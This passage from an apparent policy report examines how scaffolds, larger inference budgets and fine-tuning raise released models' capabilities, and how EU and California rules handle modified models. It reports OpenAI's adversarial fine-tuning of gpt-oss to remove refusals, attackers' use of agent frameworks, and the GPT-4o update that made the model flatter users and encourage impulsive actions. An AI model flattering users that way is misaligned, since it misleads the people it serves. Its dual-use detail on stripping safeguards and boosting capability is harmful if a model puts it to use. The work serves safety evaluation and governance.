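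Others have built similar systems. In January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced twelve previously unknown flaws. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) reports that a company called AISLE found all twelve with its own AI system. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, used chains of agents to search stolen company code for weaknesses that the thieves might exploit. The agents found more than 100 verified, serious flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. Google has also seen attackers, including both criminal groups and sophisticated, persistent hacking groups, adopt frameworks that coordinate several agents, according to Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*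 (2026).

Big Sleep's first discovery is the clearest evidence here that a scaffold can add capabilities to a released model, because the model was already public and could not have run a debugger by itself. Models improved a great deal over the next two years, so scaffolding accounts for only part of the later results.

### Why scaffolds spread

A useful scaffold can be very small. Mini-SWE-agent is roughly 100 lines of code, and with Claude Opus 4.5 it repaired 76.8% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design. Running a scaffold can also be cheap. In Starace's study, a correct answer to one of the harder questions cost between $0.23 and $1.20, depending on the model and scaffold. Goemans and colleagues note that building and testing elaborate scaffolds takes expertise and a lot of computation,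 though people with few resources have managed it.

Copying a scaffold is easier still, because it consists of ordinary code and written instructions. A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers, but once somebody publishes a good scaffold, anyone can download it and connect it to another model. It may not work as well with that model, as GPT-5.4's results in CORE-Agent show. Codex CLI and OpenCode are open source, so an outsider can start from a complete coding agent and change only what a particular purpose requires. A Chinese state-sponsored group built its own scaffold around Claude Code for an espionage campaign in 2025.

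Improvements can arrive soon after a test. In late 2025, researchers at Princeton published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, the predecessor of v1.1, using the CORE-Agent scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the following week Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, sent the team a scaffold based on Claude Code that did far better with the same model. The team spent three days checking the results, corrected some grading errors that had also held scores down, and declared the benchmark solved. Although the team specialized in evaluating agents, its original test had substantially underestimated what the model could do.

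AI systems can now do some of the work of designing scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a system that started with only a command line and revised its own scaffold in response to its results. It reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly below the reported score of mini-SWE-agent, which has a simple scaffold. Automatic design still reduces the skilled human work needed to adapt a scaffold to a model.

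The model's developer may know nothing about any of this. A company that runs its model for customers can see the requests that reach it, but not the program that sends them. If the weights are public, people can run the model on their own computers, and the developer doesn't see the requests either. Some of these users need little equipment. Wang and Huang aimed their advice on scaffolds at teams with a single graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

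### Whether the base model still sets the limit

The objection that the base model limits what a scaffold can achieve would be more convincing if stronger models also needed less help from software. A careful test of the base model at release would then miss little, and less with each generation.

Better models matter a great deal. Princeton's leaderboard lists four models that ran in the *Claude Code* scaffold on CORE-Bench Hard. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42%, Sonnet 4 scored 47%, Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% and Opus 4.5 scored 78%. Hu and colleagues compared published results on SWE-bench Verified and found a gap of 22.8 points between the best and worst Claude models in one scaffold, and 19.4 points between the best and worst scaffolds for one model. On that benchmark, the model and the scaffold made a similar difference.

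Some scaffolds also rely on abilities that weak models lack, such as recognising mistakes. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tested a design in which a second copy of the model reviews every action before the scaffold carries it out. Compared with a more conventional scaffold, this raised the success rate of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 4 points but lowered that of the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 12. The weaker model replaced two-thirds of the actions it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good.

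The claim that stronger models need less scaffolding has good support on SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands, a fairly elaborate scaffold, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. In the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores range from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. High scores leave less room for improvement, which could explain some of the narrowing. But *RoadmapBench* (2026) found the same pattern on long programming tasks that even the best model tested mostly failed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3% in one scaffold and 32.2% in another, while weaker models' scores differed by 3 to 10 points.

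METR (2026) tested whether commercial coding agents get more out of a model than METR's own general-purpose scaffolds do. Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned Claude Code and Codex to their own models, while METR has not tuned its scaffolds to any company's models. One of METR's scaffolds is a version of ReAct. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action. METR measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes about half the time.

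Neither commercial product, Claude Code or Codex, was significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier checks with other models.

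The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the commercial products, which people normally use interactively. METR's tasks allow no human input, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help even though no user was present. METR also thought that modest changes to its version of Claude Code might have improved the results moderately. Even so, the finding suggests that a competent tester with a fairly simple scaffold can get about as much out of a strong model on self-contained technical tasks as its developer can.

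Other results suggest that stronger models can gain more from a fuller scaffold on some tasks. Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a fuller scaffold, using ten models from two families. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of software faults, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. But on ProgramBench, where models recreate whole programs, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On the full set of 200 tasks, it added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers suggest that repairing a fault follows a familiar routine, which developers may have specifically trained their models to perform. Recreating a whole program takes much longer and leaves more decisions open, so a strong model has more use for the extra structure.

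*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold can matter more for a strong model than for a weaker one, even if the strong model doesn't need an elaborate scaffold. On its research tasks, the weaker model, MiniMax-M2.7, scored between 56.1% and 58.1% in every scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.7's scores varied much more. Opus scored highest in a minimal scaffold, above the 62.2% it scored in Claude Code.

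Much of this disagreement comes from using one word, "gain", for both the harm that a bad scaffold does and the benefit that a good one adds. A poorly matched scaffold can hide nearly half of what even the strongest models can do, as CORE-Agent did with GPT-5.4. Once testers have a sound basic loop with suitable tools, more elaborate scaffolds add much less. METR could detect no benefit on its tasks, and Hu and colleagues found improvements of up to about 9 points. The evidence therefore partly supports the objection. Testers have good reason to try several simple scaffolds, and less reason to fear that somebody will soon transform a strong model with a very complicated one. But nearly all of the evidence comes from programming, research and office tasks, and an improvement of a few points could matter more if it included a dangerous task that the model had previously failed.

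The most useful evidence for rules about released models would be a measurement of how much an old model gains from a scaffold written later. Few studies have measured this, but Hu and colleagues came close by running DeepSeek models from early 2025 in scaffolds that were current in 2026. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode helped DeepSeek-R1 only a little, probably because the model was too weak to use it well. It helped DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 considerably more. The much stronger V4-Pro scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. On that kind of task, then, middling models from a year or more earlier had the most left to gain, and a regulator concerned only with the newest and strongest models would no longer be testing them.

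## More computation at the time of use

People can sometimes get more from a released model by letting it compute for longer, without building a better scaffold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had agents attack simulated computer networks. Raising the agents' allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The extra computation costs money, but AISI noted that it required no particular technical sophistication from the operator.

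### Longer attempts and more attempts

Every token a model produces takes computation, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of inference compute. A user can have the model produce more tokens in sequence, in one long attempt where it reasons step by step, tests ideas and corrects mistakes. The user can also have it produce more tokens in parallel, by attempting the same problem many times from the start. These attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so someone then has to choose among the answers.

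Letting a model work longer on a problem became much more useful when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, because their training lets them turn more computation at the time of use into better answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

The value of parallel attempts is easier to calculate. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1−(1−p)^k. With p = 5% and k = 50, this is about 92%. A tester who ran the task once would therefore probably record a failure, even though a user would probably succeed by running it fifty times.

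In practice the gain is usually smaller, partly because p is normally an average over many tasks. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the other nineteen averages 5%, whether it gets one attempt or fifty. Results from the Chinese company DeepSeek fall between no gain and the gain the formula predicts. On 50 difficult tasks described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), one of its models succeeded 12% of the time on a single attempt. With four attempts it solved 26% of the tasks, where the formula predicts 40%. GPT-5 went from 62% to 82%, where the formula predicts 98%. The models fell short because they kept failing on the same tasks. A poor choice among answers can't explain the shortfall, since DeepSeek counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

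The formula also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer. Researchers often avoid this issue by measuring coverage, as *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) does when it counts a problem as solved if any one of 60 answers is correct. But a user who doesn't know the solution has to pick one answer. Picking the most common one works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, which is unlikely when p is 5%. In *Scaling over Scaling* (2025), 32 parallel answers raised a small model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 53%, whereas the formula gives more than 99.9%.

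Repetition therefore adds more to a dangerous capability when the user can easily check the results. An attacker can run attack code to see whether it works, although failed attempts may alert the defenders. A novice with fifty different laboratory protocols would have to try them in a laboratory to find out whether any worked.

### Small models with large budgets

Some newer methods combine long and parallel reasoning without needing anyone to check the answers. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) had a model write 16 solutions to a problem. A program then drew 16 random groups of four solutions and prompted the model to write an improved solution from each group. The new solutions replaced the old ones, and the process repeated for ten rounds. The program then submitted one of the final solutions at random.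 A wrong solution can still contain correct steps, so the model can sometimes assemble a right answer from several wrong ones.

The researchers tested this method on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights that anyone can download. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved with this method and with simpler ones.

| Test | One answer | Ten rounds of revising one answer | Most common of 160 answers | Recursive self-aggregation |
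|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 43.9 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 27.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.6 | 51.4 | Not tested | 56.7 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 41.9 | 43.5 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

With the new method, the small model matched much larger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and beat them on some tests. But the larger models were tested without the method, and their users could adopt it too. The gain was smallest on the knowledge test, probably because a model can't work out a fact it never learned.

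Outsiders can do the same with a model they can't download. Venkatraman and colleagues used Google's public interface to run Gemini 3 Flash on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. They could see only summaries of the model's reasoning, but they used these to raise its score from 37.8% to 59.3%. This beat Google's own high-compute system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, at about a tenth of the cost.

Goemans and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-V3.2 as a case where extra inference closed the gap with a better model. One variant, Speciale, beat Gemini 3 Pro on four mathematics tests while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. It lost on the other four tests, which covered programming, science and general expert knowledge, despite using at least twice as many tokens. Speciale is also weak evidence for gains after release, because its weights differ from those of the standard version, which DeepSeek had trained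 under stricter limits on length.

A better example from the same report involves only the standard model. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information online, many searches grew too long for the model to process at once. When DeepSeek let the model discard the record of its earlier tool use and continue, its score rose from 51.4% to 67.6%.

### How far larger budgets help

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests, run with the security company Irregular, that gave recent models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady improvement required exponentially more tokens. Even so, at the largest budget an average attempt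 cost about $10, and every attempt cost less than $60.

Larger budgets matter most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, compares the tokens that agents needed with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week's work could take billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the longest cyber tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time were about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

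Other kinds of task gain very different amounts from extra computation. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than testers typically use. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose by about 12 points when the budget went from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. Scores on FrontierMath rose by a similar amount, though the researchers used only 12 of its problems. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro also rose by only 0.3 points, but its usual budget was already as high as 16 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think extra tokens help most when a model can use them to search, revise or check its work.

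The gains also depend on the testers' rules. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added 25 points when the researchers told them whether each answer was right, and 9 when they didn't. Even the smaller figure may overstate the gain, because a model received credit for any correct submission, including one it later replaced with a wrong answer. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most tests.

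Splitting a token budget across several attempts also has mixed effects. Ten short attempts at a question from Humanity's Last Exam produced at least one correct answer 61% of the time, compared with 42% for one long attempt using the same total number of tokens. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with a split budget. No single way of using tokens worked best for every model.

Some testers have found almost no benefit from larger budgets. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely helped two models on cybersecurity tasks. A model's weakness can explain some results like this, since AISI found that older models levelled off sooner. But METR saw little change when it quadrupled the budget for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the stronger models of late 2025, so the type of task must matter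 as well. The budget at which one model stopped improving may not be enough for its successor.

### Training-compute thresholds

Many laws use training compute to decide which models face extra requirements. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. California's frontier AI law uses 10^26, as did a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold.

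Inference compute does not count towards these totals. Ord illustrates the consequences with a rule of thumb that multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying training compute by five (10^0.7). By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or nearly 10^27. Its training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold, but it would perform like a model above California's. It would need only about 27 times the usual inference compute to match a model at the EU's threshold.

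The rule is very rough. Ord took 0.7 from a range of 0.5 to 1, based on studies from 2021 and 2023, which predate reasoning models. Depending on the value used, the same model would perform like one trained with 10^26 to 10^28 operations. Ord also warns that many methods stop helping at some point, and that most of a 100,000-fold increase in computation might be wasted on a model of GPT-4's level. The HealthBench results show that the exchange rate can be close to zero on some tasks.

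Ord argues more broadly that thresholds were meant to identify dangerous models, but inference makes the danger depend on how people use them. A regulator could count inference compute as well, but the same model would then fall above or below the threshold depending on the user and the task. Ord suggests that regulators could keep the high threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from a lot of inference. This would still work at the time of release, though Ord concedes that it would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

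Ord and Goemans et al. draw opposite conclusions about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Ord expects these models to become less dangerous if good performance requires expensive inference, because downloading the weights would no longer give a user most of what the developer paid for. Goemans et al. worry that malicious users will use extra inference to get dangerous results from open-weight models instead of defeating the safeguards on a company's best model. I think who is right depends on how many results the user needs. High inference costs would discourage somebody from running a large service on stolen or downloaded weights, but they would do little to stop somebody who needs one working attack and can pay for a few hundred attempts. Ord also recognises that a user could spend heavily on a few important tasks.

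Thresholds still have practical advantages as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, without choosing any test, and most developers fall far below the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds as a way to identify models of potential concern, and recommends counting only the main training run so that nobody has to measure again after every round of fine-tuning. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews the later criticism and concludes that thresholds remain useful for screening but can't govern what happens after training. Ansari proposes adding controls at the point of use, such as monitoring by cloud providers.

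The underlying model still matters when models use extra inference. On AISI's simulated corporate network, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6, released a year and a half later, completed 9.8 with the same number. Training compute isn't the only difference between the two models, but a regulator that examined only the models with the most training would still see many of the most capable ones.

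The training-compute threshold becomes a worse filter if nobody updates it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari notes that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, while the EU's threshold has stayed the same. The European Commission can change the threshold but has no formula for doing so. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. France and Germany had pushed to raise it in 2025. Raising it would remove less advanced models from the strictest rules, but it would also allow more models that perform much better with extra inference to stay below the threshold.

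### Budgets and prices after release

The result of a release test holds only for the inference budget the testers allowed. If the success rate is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is a lower bound. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of performance against budget, and it is trying to establish how large a budget must be before increasing it stops revealing new abilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what a person with given resources could get from the model over a given period.

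As computing gets cheaper, the same spending can buy a higher success rate from the same model. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the rise is steady, each doubling of tokens adds about 5 percentage points. Suppose the price per token then halves each year. After three years, a user could buy 400 million tokens for the original price of 50 million and, if the trend held, expect a success rate of about 46%.

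## Fine-tuning, and who answers for a modified model

Unlike scaffolds and extra computation, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the result is a different model from the one the developer tested. In supervised fine-tuning, a program takes example prompts with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring method rates them, and the program adjusts the weights to favour answers like the ones that scored well.

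Fine-tuning does not have to change the whole network. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) lists several methods that take less computation. One of these, LoRA, trains a small set of extra numbers, which a user can keep in a separate file and remove later.

### Who holds the weights

When a developer updates a model on its own servers, it has both versions, so it can compare them, test the new one and restore the old one. Its customers, who have neither version, may see the same product name before and after the update and can detect the change only from the model's answers. Outside researchers who tested the old version can't repeat their tests once the developer stops offering it.

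A customer can also pay the developer to fine-tune a model on the customer's data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement: the customer prepares the data, the training runs on the developer's computers, and the developer then hosts the finished model and charges for its use. The developer can therefore test the finished model and switch it off, but it may know little about the customer's intended use, which makes it hard to choose the right tests. Hacker and Holweg suggest that the developer test the original model on standard benchmarks and the customer test the modified one in the setting where people will use it. They also recommend keeping a copy of the original. If the modified model produces something harmful, either party can give the original the same prompt. If the original behaves well, the customer's changes are probably at fault.

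A user who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune them without telling anyone. The original developer can't see the change, and can test the modified model only if the user publishes it. The user can go back to the original weights at any time, but nobody else can force them to, and the user can't withdraw the modified model once other people have copied it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

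A developer can introduce unwanted behaviour when it updates its own hosted model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT the previous May, each involving further training. The update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

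OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. It ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked to the model. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do, but also sensitive subjects like suicide and health. OpenAI tested for severe risks, such as help with bioweapons, only in models that might be at the frontier. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version and reacted favourably.

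None of the tests before launch measured sycophancy. Some staff testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the scores and the user trial looked good. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately but had worked badly together. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that guided the training, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy. An update therefore needs to be tested as a whole, even if each component has been tested separately.

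The company could at least reverse the change quickly. Complaints and internal data led it to change the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality even when it couldn't measure them precisely, to give more weight to what human testers noticed, and to sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't done so this time because it expected users to notice little difference.

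The update made the model behave worse and, as far as OpenAI reported, did not make it more capable. But it went through the same process that a more capable version would have, and the product name stayed the same. A rule that applied only to new model launches could easily have failed to cover it.

An update can also disrupt systems that other companies have built. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital that uses one AI system to score each patient's surgical risk and another, from a different supplier, to warn staff when a patient deteriorates after surgery. The second system's alarms depend partly on the first one's scores. The first supplier then retrains its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system may give worse warnings even though nobody has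 changed it.

### Estimating the worst case before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't reverse what outsiders do with them, but it can try some of the same modifications itself before release. Developers of open-weight models have often reported how reliably the released version refuses dangerous requests. Those results are of limited use if a determined user can train the refusals away.

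*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding approach, applied to gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, these OpenAI researchers used the company's best reinforcement learning methods to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version only to stop refusing requests. They also trained the others in one of the two fields, with access to a web browser and, for cybersecurity, a terminal.

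The training made a large difference on some biology tests. OpenAI's released version scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts. It improved partly because it no longer refused, and partly because its knowledge and searching were better. But the model remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

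The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a stronger OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On tests run by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two did about equally well.

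In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The fine-tuned model usually failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, which OpenAI's original training had already tried to correct. Repeated attempts could have helped, but the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each, probably too many for an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network.

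OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model hadn't reached the High threshold in either field. The company also considered whether the release would make the best freely available models much more dangerous. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably understated what people could already do with them.

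Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this second argument. A series of releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last. They therefore recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well.

The estimate may also be too low. The training data was fairly small and left out real, previously unknown software flaws. The scaffolds were basic, and better ones might compensate for some of the model's poor time management. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training text, and an attacker could try putting it back. The study is still far more informative than a test of the released version alone, but it estimates only what a well-funded attacker could have done in 2025.

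### The EU's one-third rule

The EU AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model, the company that places it on the market, to document the model. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model takes on these duties, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give an answer.

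The Commission counts any further training by the provider, before or after release, as part of the same model's life. An update like the one to GPT-4o therefore doesn't create a new model, but the provider's duties continue. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, for example, commit to keeping each model's safety report up to date. The provider must also add the compute used in later training to the model's total. A model that starts at 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the level at which the Act presumes "high impact capabilities", would cross that level after another 10^24.

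If a different company modifies the model, it becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's service, it may be unclear which of them made the change. The Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would often point to the developer.

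By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could have 250 billion weights and have been trained on 20 trillion tokens. A modifier would become a provider by using more than 10^25 operations, which would mean training all the weights on about 6.7 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand books, takes 1.5 × 10^20 operations, about 1/67,000 of the threshold.

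Much more consequential changes also fall below the threshold. The table applies the cost shares from the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues and from Epoch AI's study of reasoning models to this example.

| Modification | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of original training compute | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | 3 × 10^21 |
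| Fine-tuning on checked solutions to coding puzzles | Over 22 on a coding test | About 0.04% | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Training to reason at length | About 9 on a science test | Probably under 20% | Under 6 × 10^24 |
| EU line for becoming a provider | Not considered | Over 33% | Over 10^25 |

The gains come from particular tests on older models and might not recur on this one. But the third row describes the kind of training that separated OpenAI's o1 from its predecessor, one of the largest improvements of recent years. An outsider who gave a downloaded model the same kind of training would probably not become its provider under the one-third rule.

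The threshold for becoming a provider changes if the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it. For a model in the Act's highest-risk class, the threshold then falls to a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The outsider in this example might become a provider by training the same model in the same way, because its developer didn't disclose the original training compute.

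An earlier draft set a much stricter, fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations, the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reports in *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. Based on the shares in the table, fine-tuning the example model on coding puzzles would have used four times that many.

### Why the line is high

The Commission wants companies to be able to build on existing models without taking on a developer's paperwork. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses don't develop general-purpose models of their own. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters can't document how somebody else trained it, and a regulator would learn little from thousands of reports by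 modifiers like this. Even a modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and training data, unless the original model was in the highest-risk class, in which case it must also assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

The line is relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. If the line were a fixed amount of compute, someone could fine-tune a small model on more data than a large one before becoming a provider. The Commission also argues that a developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification that crosses the line will change the risks. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which makes experiments like the one on gpt-oss more important. The Commission accepts that few modifications may cross the line now, and says it may change its approach as the technology and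 market develop.

Compute measures the effort behind a modification, however, and one that uses little compute can do more harm than one that uses a lot. Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with a structured check for new or increased risks. As *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises their scheme, minor fine-tuning, standing instructions and giving a model documents to consult would normally be insubstantial. Extensive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and breaking a model's safeguards would be substantial. A company that made a substantial change would also become the "manufacturer" under EU product liability law, and might have to pay for harm caused by defects. Their test would catch dangerous changes that use little compute. But a small company would have to judge the risks of its modification to find out whether it had a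 duty to assess them, whereas it can usually work out its compute in a few minutes.

Neither test would do much about a criminal who fine-tunes a downloaded model in private, because only someone who places a model on the market is a provider. Compute thresholds also give developers a reason to start from someone else's model. Ansari cites research that lists fine-tuning a smaller existing model as one of four ways to reach leading capabilities while staying below a training-compute threshold.

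A company can also take on duties under the Act without changing any weights. Schnurr explains that if a company turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, the new purpose makes it the provider of a "high-risk" system. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from late 2027 at the earliest. They would cover the recruiting tool, while the chatbot's developer would remain responsible for the underlying model.

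### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have regulated models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new regulated model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

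For a model just above the bill's minimum size, the bill's threshold was close to the EU's, since a third of 10^26 operations is about 3.3 × 10^25. But the bill's threshold was a fixed amount, at least until a state agency revised it, while the EU's scales with the original model's compute. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the bill's threshold would have been 3% of the original compute, compared with 33% for the EU's.

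The larger difference was in how the bill treated copies of a model that fell below the line. It created a category of "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. Before training began, the original developer needed a written safety protocol with a procedure for testing whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar disasters. The protocol had to explain in detail how the tests dealt with later modifications, including fine-tuning, new tools and the removal of safeguards. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to stop derivatives from causing such harm. AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also required the developer to re-evaluate the model's capabilities and safeguards every year.

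For most fine-tuned models, then, the original developer would have remained responsible, and the person who did the fine-tuning would have had no duties under the bill. This put responsibility on the party with the most knowledge and money, but the burden was heaviest for developers that published their weights, because they would have had to anticipate modifications they couldn't see. The bill limited this burden somewhat by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled, and by holding them responsible for harm only if their own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it.

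The drafting was also uneven. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies covered only those whose fine-tuning used up to 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Most fine-tuning costs far less, so a cheaply modified copy would have counted as a derivative only under another clause, such as the one on copies combined with other software. SB 53, which California adopted the following year, uses the phrase "substantially modified" instead.

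### Models that keep learning

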